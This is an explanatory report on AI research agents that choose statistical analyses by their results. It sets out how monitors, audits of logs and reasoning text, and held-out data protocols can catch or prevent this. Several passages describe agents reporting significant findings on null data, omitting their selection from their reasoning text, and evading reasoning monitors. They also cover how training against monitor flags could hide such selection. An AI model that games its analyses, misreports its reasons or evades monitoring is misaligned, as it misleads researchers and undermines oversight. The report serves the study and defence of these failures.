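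Newer models did not reproduce this effect. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts. They rebuilt the data file because the published one listed the wrong country for some respondents. With Sonnet 4.6, their results were much the same as those of Miao and colleagues. Among agents whose analyses passed a methodological review, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the direction of its assigned opinion.

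At least one newer model, Luna, still selects analyses by their results. It ignored the assigned opinions but reported significant findings in 97 of 99 null trials. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave Luna a more realistic request, from a team that works with groups favouring more open immigration and wants the most compelling finding for a policy brief. In 13 of 20 runs on the full data, Luna led with the same analysis, which links higher immigration to lower support for government help for the unemployed. When the request came from a team with the opposite view, it led with that analysis in 11 of 20 runs. The client's politics made little difference, but further runs on subsets of the countries showed that Luna chose this analysis more often when its p-value was small.

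Other wording can still sway the newer models. In a separate experiment, Liu added a sentence to the forecasting prompt saying either that prior research points to a genuine signal or that forecasting is very unlikely to work. The samples were the same in both cases, and some contained a real predictor. Opus reported success in 61% of them after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one. For Sol the rates were 59% and 19%, and for Terra 87% and 34%. A claim about earlier evidence is a legitimate reason to demand more or less from new data, which an assigned opinion is not, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But a researcher who describes a hypothesis as promising may get a more favourable verdict from the same data. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues also examine how prompting affects agents' statistical choices, in their 2026 working paper *Do Claude Code and Codex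 p-hack?*

### Running the alternatives or only reading about them

The agents in these studies mostly ran their alternative analyses as code. In the employment trials they counted dozens or hundreds of tests, and with the restaurant data almost all of them fitted a regression before they wrote a script. If every regression had gone through an approved tool, the test log would have recorded most of this search, and the significance threshold would have tightened with each test. The rates of 54% to 98% therefore come from agents that faced no penalty for running more tests. They show that agents tend to choose by results, but they don't measure how often an agent facing that penalty would print a table of means and choose from that instead.

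Liu's experiment with the 5% rule comes somewhat closer, because the agents had to account for the specifications they evaluated. Choosing predictors by reading output they didn't count would have raised their false positive rates, which were only 0% to 3%. However, Sol and Terra had become so strict that they also rejected most real effects, and this strictness could have kept their rates low despite a good deal of uncounted selection.

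A direct experiment would use null data and allow each agent only one logged test. Half the agents would see a table of 20 subgroup differences before choosing a subgroup, and the other half would see only the subgroups' names. The tests in the second group should be significant about 5% of the time, and any excess in the first group would come from reading the table. Showing some agents in the first group differences with standard errors, others bare means, and others raw rows would also measure how well a model can identify the strongest comparison from printed numbers.

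An agent doesn't have to judge this well to cause damage. Suppose that ten of the 20 subgroups have only a sixteenth as many patients as the other ten. Their differences vary four times as much by chance, so an agent that simply picks the largest difference, ignoring the number of patients, will almost always pick one of these ten. If the drug does nothing, its false positive rate is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

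compared with 0.64 for an agent that always finds the smallest p-value. Even this crude reading of the table produces eight times the nominal error rate.

The closest evidence about reading alone comes from people. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked participants to explore synthetic datasets through charts and report what they noticed. The researchers knew which relationships were real, and more than 60% of the reported insights were false. That share depends on how many real relationships the data contained, so it can't be compared directly with the agents' false positive rates. The participants also saw charts, while a research agent often reads its results as rows of digits.

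## What a monitor can learn from the reasoning text

An agent that picks a subgroup from a printed table may write down its reason for picking it. A monitor, which can be a person or another model, reads the agent's reasoning text, its actions or both to find a specified behaviour. To find uncharged selection, the monitor has to answer four questions:

- What output about the data did the agent read before it chose a test?
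- Which other analyses did it consider?
- Why did it choose this one?
- Does the test log charge for the others?

The transcript usually shows what the agent read, and the test log shows which tests it ran. The hypotheses it considered but did not test, and its reason for choosing the one it tested, may appear only in the reasoning text.

### Three passages about subgroup 14

In the trial, the agent printed 20 differences and then ran one logged test, on subgroup 14, with p = 0.01. Suppose that between the table and the test it wrote one of these invented passages:

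> Subgroup 14 has the largest difference in the table. That looks the most promising, so I will test it.

> Subgroup 14 is the patients with kidney disease. The kidneys clear this drug, so it should reach higher levels in these patients. I will test subgroup 14.

> The file has no missing values. Next I will run the test for subgroup 14.

| Question | Largest difference | Kidney disease | No reason given |
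|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The table | The table, according to the transcript | The table, according to the transcript |
| What else did it consider? | Apparently all 20 subgroups | Unknown | Unknown |
| Why subgroup 14? | Its large difference | Medical knowledge, if the passage is accurate | Unknown |
| Does the log charge for the others? | No | No, but there may be nothing to charge for | No, but there may be nothing to charge for |

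In the passage about the largest difference, the agent comes close to admitting that it chose the test after seeing the data. The monitor can check the passage against the table, treat the test as one of 20, and raise the p-value from 0.01 to about 0.18. But the passage doesn't show what the agent would have done with other data. It might have planned to test kidney patients anyway and mentioned the large difference only as encouragement, which would make 0.18 too high. Or it might have pooled the favourable subgroups if several had shown a small benefit, and then a correction for 20 comparisons would be too small.

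The kidney passage may give the agent's real reason for choosing subgroup 14, or it may be a justification the agent found after the table drew its attention to that subgroup. A capable model could probably write a plausible medical reason for many of the 20 subgroups. If the agent wrote about kidney disease before it printed the table, the table can't have suggested the idea. But the agent might still have dropped the idea if the results had been discouraging, so an early statement is good evidence of an independent choice, but not proof.

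The monitor can also check where subgroup 14 ranks in the table. Suppose it starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that this agent always picks the most extreme subgroup, and a 90% chance that it picks for unrelated reasons. If the drug does nothing, an agent that follows the table lands on the most extreme subgroup every time, and an agent that ignores the table does so one time in 20. Finding that subgroup 14 is the most extreme raises the 10% to

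0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

This calculation uses no reasoning text, so it works equally well when the agent gives no reason. It is weakest when the medical reason is good. If the drug does help kidney patients most, subgroup 14 will often rank first in the table, and the calculation cannot show whether the agent chose it from medical knowledge or from the table.

When the reasoning text gives no reason for selecting a hypothesis, a monitor can conclude almost nothing from that alone. The agent may have had no reason worth writing down, or the provider's summary may have left it out. A monitor that took the missing reason as evidence that the agent did nothing wrong would clear every agent that selects hypotheses without explaining why.

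### What access to the records adds

A monitor often has less than this. A reader of a finished paper has neither the reasoning text nor the table. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much the missing records matter for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. Both systems produce several candidate experiments and use a scoring step to decide which one to develop or report.

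Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method by its training and validation results and use the test data only for the final evaluation. Choosing by test results is much like choosing subgroup 14 from the table. To see whether the scoring step did this, Luo and colleagues gave it sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst on all the data. They reversed the order of only the test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

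Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect such faults. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor and gave it written rules for recognising each of four faults, including selection after seeing the results. For each fault, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Records | Accuracy, all four faults | Accuracy, selection | Cases of selection found | Sound projects flagged for selection |
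|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The paper alone was nearly useless to the auditor, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The logs and code doubled the share of selection cases that the auditor found, but hardly changed the number of false alarms. False alarms matter more when selection is uncommon. If one project in ten involved selection, instead of half, only about 22% of this auditor's flags for selection would be correct.

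The experiment added logs and code together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The auditor's task was also easier than the one in the trial. Every rejected candidate had left its own results in the logs, so the auditor could compare the paper with all the experiments. In the trial, the 19 rejected subgroups leave only 19 rows in a printed table, which an agent might have produced for some other purpose.

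Logs can also contain reasons that the finished paper omits. In one run, Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data with a synthetic dataset. The reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping, but the paper didn't mention the replacement.

How an agent organises its records also affects what an auditor can find. The auditors in *DiscoveryAgent* looked for false claims in reports where researchers had altered 25 of 50 claims. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect auditor. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's structured record and 0.268 with the report alone. It also scored below 0.965 with the records of Kosmos and the plain coding agent. One of its misses resembles unrecorded hypothesis selection. The researchers had deleted a warning from the coding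 agent's report that the same validation data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the agent's folder, but it was scattered over separate experiments, and all three auditors missed it.

Human reviewers also needed help with the records. In a small trial with four people in each group, those who had only a paper and its code submitted 21 findings in an hour, one of which matched an error the researchers had inserted. Those who could also question an auditing agent about the full record submitted 33, of which 14 matched.

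These results concern false claims, which an auditor can check against a number in the record. Bertran and colleagues likewise gave their AI auditor every transcript, tool call and piece of code so it could verify that the reported numbers matched the computed ones. The agent in the trial would pass this check because the tool did return p = 0.01.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers, but readers can't yet count on getting them. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) argues that searching through specifications by prompting an AI assistant leaves no auditable record by default, whereas an analyst searching by hand had to make an effort to leave no trail. Voluntary disclosure hasn't worked well even for the much simpler question of whether AI was used. The same paper cites a study by He and Bu of 5,114 journals,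 which found that 70% had policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 disclosed any.

### Why methodological review passes selected analyses

A reviewer can have accurate information about an analysis and still miss the selection, because the analysis may be reasonable. Miao and colleagues had the analyses from their assigned-opinion experiment reviewed twice. Both AI and human reviewers received the research question, a description of the data and a structured summary of the analysis, which covered the outcome, the exposure, sample restrictions, control variables, the model and the standard errors. They had to decide whether any methodological error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

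Agents with opposing opinions reached opposite conclusions from the same data, yet the AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). Three human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI agent had produced them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Pass rates didn't differ significantly between the opposing sides, so the reviewers weren't simply catching one side's errors.

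The reviewers also often disagreed. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. Better agreement would not have solved the problem, because the summary described only the chosen analysis and did not show how the agent had arrived at it. A summary of the trial analysis, for example, would describe a comparison of treated and untreated patients in subgroup 14, which would give a reviewer no reason to object.

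The agents' reasoning text held more information. Miao and colleagues quote two agents that had fitted nearly identical regressions and obtained negative estimates of how immigration affects support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration opinion took the estimates as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with the pro-immigration opinion wrote that "the pooled OLS approach likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to add controls for country and survey year. (OLS stands for ordinary least squares.)

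A monitor that read only the second agent's text would find a reasonable statistical reason, as in the kidney passage, because differences between countries can distort such a regression. The monitor can see the problem only by comparing the two agents, each of which judged unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones. One agent's text on one dataset isn't enough, because the monitor would need to know how the same agent would have reacted to a positive estimate.

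### Stated reasons and measured behaviour

Gunsilius and colleagues could compare an agent's stated reasons with its behaviour because they also ran the agent on other samples. Their immigration data covered 154,921 survey respondents in 46 countries. GPT-6-Luna, working for a team that favoured more open immigration, fitted the same regression to each of six questions about welfare and led with the one about government support for the unemployed. A ten-percentage-point increase in a country's immigrant share was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

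After the first regression in this search, Luna wrote in its log that the remaining ones were a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model." It later wrote that it had chosen the unemployment question because "it has the clearest negative estimate." A monitor that read only the first remark would have seen a careful agent limiting its own search and missed the direct statement that the results had decided the choice.

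The measured behaviour supports the second remark. Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna on random subsets of the countries. When the data were at least as favourable as the original, Luna chose this analysis 2.42 times as often as it did overall. Luna may have intended to avoid a search, if it can be said to have intentions, but its choice of analysis still depended on the data.

The log was less useful for working out how large the correction should be. A Bonferroni correction for the six questions would raise the p-value to 0.074. The correction based on the reruns raised it only to 0.030, and the finding remained significant even after allowing for the limited number of reruns. The two corrections control different error rates, but a researcher who had to choose one would find the result significant only with the second.

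Claude Sonnet 5.5 did nearly the opposite with the minimum-wage data. It declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks, and its selection multiplier was almost exactly 1. A monitor that corrected for all 30 looks would have multiplied the p-value by 30, even though the reruns didn't show that Sonnet's choice depended on the data. Sonnet often recognised the study, so its consistent choice may partly reflect memory. Two cases are too few to show that candid agents select less, but they do show that the number of looks an agent admits to is a poor measure of how strongly the data influenced its choice.

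A monitor may also give too much weight to an agent's explanation. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six agents each completed a step and filed a report. A defect entered at one of the first five steps, and an auditing model had to name the step. In one version, no agent had named the right step in 59.5% of cases. In those cases, the auditor identified the step 4.1% of the time when it read the reports and 60.3% of the time when it read the raw documents. When Arslan deleted only the clause in each report that said where the agent suspected the defect began, the auditor's accuracy rose to 45.2%.

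Deleting the agents' conclusions lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% when one of the agents had named the right step. Whether to hide the conclusions therefore depends on how often they are right. For the trial, the monitor could judge the table, the code and the order of events before reading the agent's explanation. That would at least show whether the explanation changed its verdict. Nobody seems to have tested this for selection in data analysis, which differs a good deal from finding a faulty step in a supply chain.

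### Summaries and omitted causes

Much of this depends on reading the agent's original reasoning text, but the providers of many commercial models, including Luna and Sol, return only a summary. A monitor may therefore see that the agent "reviewed subgroup results and selected a test" without seeing the remark about the largest difference.

An experiment with open-weight models, whose full reasoning text is available, suggests how much a reader can miss without that text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint in the prompt had influenced a model's answer. Across 12 models, an acknowledgement of the hint appeared only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.3%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would find an acknowledgement in about 33% of cases, and someone who read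 the full reasoning text would find one in about 88%. For someone who read a provider's summary of the reasoning, the share would presumably be somewhere in between.

A more basic limit is that even the full text may omit the real cause of the model's choice, as in the 11.8%. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it states what determined that choice. A hint is also easier to acknowledge than a pattern in a table, because the researcher planted it as a separate item. An agent that considers 20 differences, some medical background and the user's wishes at once may have no single cause to report, so 88% may be too high an estimate for data analysis.

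Unfaithful reasoning text can still help a monitor. An agent might cite kidney disease to justify its choice but remark in passing that subgroup 14 also "shows a strong signal". The monitor can then tell that the agent had noticed the difference, even though the agent didn't give it as the reason. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect a behaviour from the text, whether or not the text explains the behaviour correctly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues developed. In the first, researchers change something in the prompt or environment and check whether a monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In the second, the monitor looks for evidence of a valid route to a correct answer. In the third, the monitor tries to detect a property of the model's behaviour that others have labelled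 independently, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

The test that changes the prompt suits the trial well. A researcher could show an agent the table in some runs and only the names of the subgroups in others. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score for tests of this type, taken from a benchmark called MonitorBench. Adapted to the trial, let X = 1 if the agent sees the table, Y = 1 if it chooses subgroup 14, and Z = 1 if the monitor attributes the choice to the table. The score is

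min( Pr(Z = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1) / R, 1 ),

where R is the smallest share of those choices that the table can have caused.

Suppose the agent chooses subgroup 14 in 65 of 100 runs with the table, but in only 5 of 100 without it. The table must account for at least 60 of the 65 choices, so R is 60/65. If the monitor attributes 48 of the 65 to the table, the score is (48/65)/(60/65), or 0.8. A monitor that attributes every choice to the table gets a perfect 1, so a researcher would also need to know how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

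Newer models don't necessarily do better on such tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model released in September 2026, discusses a decline. According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra is significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning text contains less evidence of the model's misbehaviour. The decline appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, where nobody had encouraged the model to hide anything.

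OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their reasoning text under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. None of these tests measured selection in data analysis. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and took this to mean that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Those tasks would include selecting a result by finding the largest of 20 numbers.

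### Comparisons that need no written steps

An agent may leave a comparison out of its reasoning text because it didn't need to write it down. Language models usually do better on long calculations when they write down intermediate results, but an agent with the table already in its context window may be able to spot a conspicuously large number without writing anything first. "I will test subgroup 14" could then be the first visible sign that the agent had already compared subgroups.

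There is some evidence that models form judgements before they write any reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources of information, with written reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source described its methods in a scientific style, but they treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones. The paper concludes that this bias exists before the written reasoning begins and that the reasoning doesn't correct it.

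This evidence is about trusting sources, but a similar experiment on choosing subgroups would be easy to run. A researcher could show an agent many tables with the subgroup labels in random order, tell it to name a subgroup to test without writing any reasoning, and count how often it names the most extreme one. An agent that does this far more than one time in 20 can compare the subgroups without writing the comparison down. A monitor should then give little weight to the absence of a comparison in that agent's reasoning text.

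Changes in model design could make such unwritten steps more common. Looped language models do more computation per word by passing information through the same layers several times. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses a related technique called recurrent depth, and that this makes its reasoning traces less legible. If that is right, comparisons that older models had to write out may disappear from the text even though no one has tried to hide them.

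### Using an imperfect monitor

A monitor can be useful even if it misses some selection, because some agents state their selection openly. Luna wrote that it chose the clearest estimate, which a monitor could easily flag. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports OpenAI's statement that monitoring reasoning text helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in its models.

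The benefit in the trial depends on how often the agent discloses its choice. Suppose that the drug does nothing and that the agent picks the most extreme subgroup in half its runs. The researcher corrects for 20 comparisons when the monitor catches this and otherwise uses the uncorrected 0.05 threshold. The table shows the result if the agent's disclosure rate doesn't depend on the data and the monitor raises no false alarms. The middle rows use the disclosure rates that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports for readers of the answers alone and for readers of the full reasoning text.

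| Share of selecting runs caught | Runs flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35% |
| 33% | 16% | 25% |
| 88% | 44% | 9% |
| All | 50% | 5% |

A monitor that catches 88% of selections removes most of the excess false positives, but the error rate is still nearly twice the nominal rate. The researcher can't assume that the unflagged tests are free of selection, because they include selections the agent didn't mention.

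The same table shows why penalising an agent for such statements could backfire. If a developer trained an agent to avoid every sentence that the monitor flags, the agent might stop choosing from the table, as the developer wants, or it might keep choosing in the same way and stop writing about it. In the second case, if disclosure fell from 88% to 33%, the share of flagged runs would drop from 44% to 16% and the training would appear to have worked, but the false positive rate would have risen from 9% to 25%. The developer could discover this by checking the agent's findings on null data, but not by counting flags.

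A milder version of the problem can arise without training. If an agent knows from its instructions that the threshold tightens whenever its reasoning text mentions a comparison, it has an incentive to leave comparisons out of that text. The designer could avoid this by not telling the agent about the rule, or by tightening the threshold whenever the table is printed, whether or not the agent comments on it. The second option brings back the difficulty of tightening the threshold for routine checks.

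Developers could also reward models for openness in their reasoning text. *Learning to Be Monitored* proposes three training methods meant to make this text reveal more when something in the prompt or environment has influenced the model. For a research agent, that influence would be the printed table. Comparing runs with and without the table would show whether the training had changed the agent's choices or only its account of them.

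## Keeping the test data away from the agent until it commits

A monitor has to work out why the agent chose subgroup 14. This is unnecessary if the agent chooses using one set of patients and the test uses another. The p-value is then valid whether the agent followed the table, medical knowledge or the user's wishes, and whether or not the agent states the reason in its reasoning text.

### Why the choice becomes harmless

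Divide the patients at random into an exploration half, D, and a held-out half, D′. The agent reads only D and settles on an analysis Q. For any analysis q that it might choose,

Pr(p_q(D′) ≤ α | Q = q) = Pr(p_q(D′) ≤ α) ≤ α.

The equality holds because Q depends only on D and on the randomness in the agent's own text generation, and D′ is independent of both. The inequality is the ordinary guarantee for an analysis fixed in advance. Together they give the guarantee a reader of the agent's report needs. The proof doesn't require a list of analyses or a limit on what the agent learned from D, so the agent may read every row of D, run 300 regressions and keep the best one. Biau uses the same conditioning step to show that a selected estimate converges on the true value again once it is evaluated on an independent sample.

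Take the trial of a useless drug in 20 subgroups. The agent prints the 20 differences for the exploration half and picks the most extreme. A test on those same patients would reject 64% of the time. The held-out patients in that subgroup are different people, whose luck had no part in the choice, so a test on them rejects 5% of the time. The held-out difference is also free of the upward bias that comes from picking the largest of 20. (If the researcher reports only significant held-out results, those will still exaggerate the effect on average.)

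### The protocol

The proof requires that the agent not see the held-out half of the data before it commits, so a separate program, the controller, has to run the procedure.

1. Before the agent opens any file, the controller splits the data at random by sampling unit.
2. The agent explores its part freely.
3. The agent submits a script that reads a file in the same format and returns one p-value, together with the claim that the test would support.
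4. The controller runs the script on the held-out part, in a place the agent cannot read.
5. The controller returns the result in a fixed format, without the script's printed output or error messages, which could contain rows.

The sampling unit is whatever the study drew or assigned independently, here the patient. Suppose the file has two visits per patient, and the controller splits it by row, with one visit from each patient in each half. If the two visits correlate at 0.8, a patient who did well by chance in one half usually did well in the other. An agent that picks the most extreme of 20 subgroups then gets a false positive on the held-out rows in about 37% of trials.

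The script has to fix the subgroup, the outcome, the exclusions, any transformation and the model. It can contain rules for the held-out data, such as taking logarithms if the pooled outcomes are skewed, as long as the whole procedure is a valid test. A script that loops over the 20 subgroups and returns the smallest p-value is not valid, because it runs the search on the held-out half. The controller could catch it by shuffling the treatment labels in the exploration half several hundred times and running the script on each copy. A valid test should reject in about 5% of the copies, and this one would reject in about 64%.

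### How information crosses the barrier

An agent can learn about the held-out patients without seeing any of their rows. Suppose half the patients are held out, and the study's codebook lists the 20 subgroup differences for the full file. If the agent picks the most extreme difference in the codebook, the held-out test gives a false positive in about 29% of trials. The agent can also calculate the held-out differences exactly. Each full-file difference is the average of the two half-file differences, so the agent can double it and subtract the exploration difference. If it then picks the most extreme held-out difference, the false positive rate is back at 64%. Missing values filled in by a model fitted to the whole file can also leak information about the held-out patients. The safe order is to split the file first and compute everything else afterwards.

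Clusters shared between the two halves of the data are a related problem. The immigration data that Gunsilius and colleagues used cover only 46 countries, and the share of immigrants is measured by country. A split by respondent would put every country, and whatever else is unusual about it, in both halves. A split by country avoids this but leaves only 23 countries for the test. In a trial that assigns each patient to treatment separately within a hospital, patients from one hospital can usually go into different halves, because the test compares treated and untreated patients at the same hospital.

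Repeated submissions undo the protection more directly. An agent that submits the 20 subgroups one after another, each at the 0.05 threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, the same as if the data had not been split. The controller therefore has to count all submissions against the same held-out data, across sessions. Suppose the first test fails, and the researcher starts a new session with a prompt that suggests looking at older patients. The new agent's context doesn't contain the first result, but the prompt depends on it, so the next test counts as a second submission. Similarly, a researcher who runs ten agents and reports only the one that passed has made ten submissions.

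An agent that remembers published results from the full dataset already knows something about the held-out half before the controller splits the data. Using new, unpublished data avoids this.

### What the split costs

Suppose a test on the full sample has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, power is approximately Φ(δ − 1.96), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is the true effect divided by its standard error. Power of 80% requires δ = 2.80. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, so δ falls to 1.98, and

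Φ(1.98 − 1.96) ≈ 0.51.

Holding out 80% of the patients instead of half would give 71% power but leave the agent only a fifth to explore. With half held out, the study would need twice as many patients to get back to 80% power.

This calculation assumes that the agent submits the right hypothesis. Suppose that only one of the 20 subgroups benefits, and that a test of it on all its patients would have 80% power. The chance of finding the effect depends on the procedure:

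| Procedure | Chance of finding the effect |
|---|---|
| Researcher names the right subgroup in advance; test uses all patients | 80% |
| Agent names the right subgroup for medical reasons; test uses the held-out half | 51% |
| Tool tests all 20 subgroups on all patients with the Bonferroni correction | 41% |
| Agent picks the most extreme subgroup in the exploration half; test uses the held-out half | 22% |

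The last figure is low because the affected subgroup has the most extreme exploration difference only about 44% of the time, and the held-out test detects the effect in 51% of those cases. When the possible analyses form a short list, correcting for all of them on the full sample is better than splitting it. Splitting is most useful when nobody can write the list down, which is usually true of an agent that writes its own code. Correcting on the full sample by rerunning the agent afterwards, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, also avoids setting aside half the patients.

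### Fixing everything in advance, or collecting new data each time

The researcher can avoid the loss of power by having the agent commit before it sees any data. The agent writes the complete script from the codebook, tries it on invented data with the same columns, and submits it. The test then uses every patient and needs no correction for selection. The drawback, as Nakkiran and Błasiok describe it, is that researchers can't explore the data's structure to form hypotheses. The agent would also have to anticipate outliers and coding errors and provide a rule for each. If the script crashes on the real file and the agent repairs it after reading the error, the plan is no longer entirely independent of the data. Full pre-specification therefore suits a question the researcher already has, such as whether the drug works overall, better than it suits an open-ended search.

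At the other extreme, the agent could get new data for every hypothesis. Dwork and colleagues call this the "textbook" advice. They point out that when new data are too expensive, a researcher has to split the existing data into one part per hypothesis, as Sargsyan's system does with its validation data. Smith adds that the researcher must know the number of parts beforehand, and that everyone who shares the dataset must agree on how to split it. Fresh data remove only the selection, so the test log and its correction for the number of tests are still necessary.

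Fresh data are much easier to get when the subject is a computer program. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DISCO, a system that looks for patterns in a generative model's output, such as how often the model draws orange cats when asked for cats in kitchens. An agent proposes a pattern. For each test, DISCO sends the model a new batch of prompts, computes a p-value from the new outputs, and converts it to an e-value. If it tests the same pattern again, it draws another new batch and multiplies the e-values.

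Without formal tests, the false discovery rates of existing search methods ranged from about 40% to 95%. Madras and colleagues then let each method search with half its queries, tested the patterns it found on new queries from the other half, and corrected for the number of patterns. This brought the rate close to the 10% target but reduced true discoveries by 36% on average. DISCO recovers some of that loss by adjusting the correction to the number of patterns it actually tested. To make this valid, its standard version hides the outputs from the part of the system that chooses the next pattern and shows it only a coarse category for each earlier e-value.

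Researchers analyzing a medical trial can't get new data by running another batch of prompts. Madras and colleagues note that a query budget limits their system, whereas a fixed dataset limits ordinary data analysis. They leave data reuse as an open question.

### Reusing the held-out half

Researchers with a fixed dataset often test on the same held-out data many times. So do participants in competitions run by the company Kaggle, who repeatedly submit prediction models and receive scores from a hidden test set. A second, unused test set decides the final ranking. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first test set. Smith cites an observation by Blum and Hardt that a participant can do well on such a leaderboard using only the scores, without consulting the training data.

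Counting the submissions isn't enough if the controller returns detailed results. Suppose an agent submits each of the 20 subgroups and receives 20 held-out differences and p-values, none of them significant after correction. It then pools the subgroups in which the drug seemed to help and submits that as test 21. Like the pooled test built from a printed table, this test passes in roughly 20% of trials of a useless drug, even at the corrected threshold, because the agent used the held-out results to choose which subgroups to pool.

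Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate the same effect on a larger scale in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and a random label for each of 20,000 records, then split the records into a training half and a held-out half. An analyst kept variables whose correlations with the label were strong and had the same sign in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out half but only 50% on new data, because the label was random.

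### Thresholdout

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a function φ that gives each record a value between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a classifier labels the record correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to estimate the average of φ in the population. Thresholdout has a tolerance T, such as 0.04, and a budget B, and it handles each query as follows:

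1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the average of φ on the exploration half and on the held-out half.
3. It adds random noise to T and checks whether the two averages differ by more than the result.
4. If they don't, it returns the exploration average, and the budget stays the same.
5. If they do, it returns the held-out average plus noise, subtracts 1 from the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.

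If a classifier is right for 56% of the exploration records and 55% of the held-out ones, Thresholdout will probably return 56%. The analyst could have calculated that figure without it, and so learns only that the two halves roughly agree. If the figures are 63% and 50%, Thresholdout will probably return something near 50% and use up some of the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy. In a second experiment, in which 20 variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

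The guarantee covers m queries, each of which may depend on all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population average until the analyst has submitted B queries whose averages on the exploration data are badly wrong. The required number of held-out records grows only with the logarithm of m, so the analyst can submit a great many queries as long as few of them overfit.

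The proof uses differential privacy, a property originally meant to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε Pr(M(S′) ∈ O).

One record can therefore barely change the answers or anything the analyst computes from them. This is true however the analyst reasons, so the proof does not depend on how a research agent chooses its next query.

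That argument fails if the agent can print the held-out rows, because Thresholdout's answers are then no longer its only source of information. With access to both halves, it could submit Smith's contrived variable, which equals 1 for every record in the files and 0 for any other. Both averages would be 1, so Thresholdout would confirm the result without using any of the budget. More likely, the agent would read the held-out outcomes and pick a subgroup that did well in both halves, and Thresholdout would confirm a difference due to chance. The held-out file has to be stored where the agent's code cannot open it, and no amount of added noise can substitute for that.

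The guarantee also requires large datasets. The proof in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) sets the noise level at σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)), and the simpler of its two sample-size conditions requires at least 2B/(στ) held-out records. For m = 100 queries, a tolerance τ of 0.1, β = 0.05 and a budget B of only 5, that is about 860,000 records. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiments used less strict settings and a different kind of noise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the good results with 10,000 held-out records, though those results are evidence that the method can work in practice.

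### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok propose a simpler arrangement, the Generic Holdout, for researchers who only want to confirm a few hypotheses. It returns pass or fail for each hypothesis, never the p-value or effect size. If a researcher submits up to s hypotheses, stops after k of them pass, and tests each at threshold p, the chance of confirming any false hypothesis is at most s^k p.

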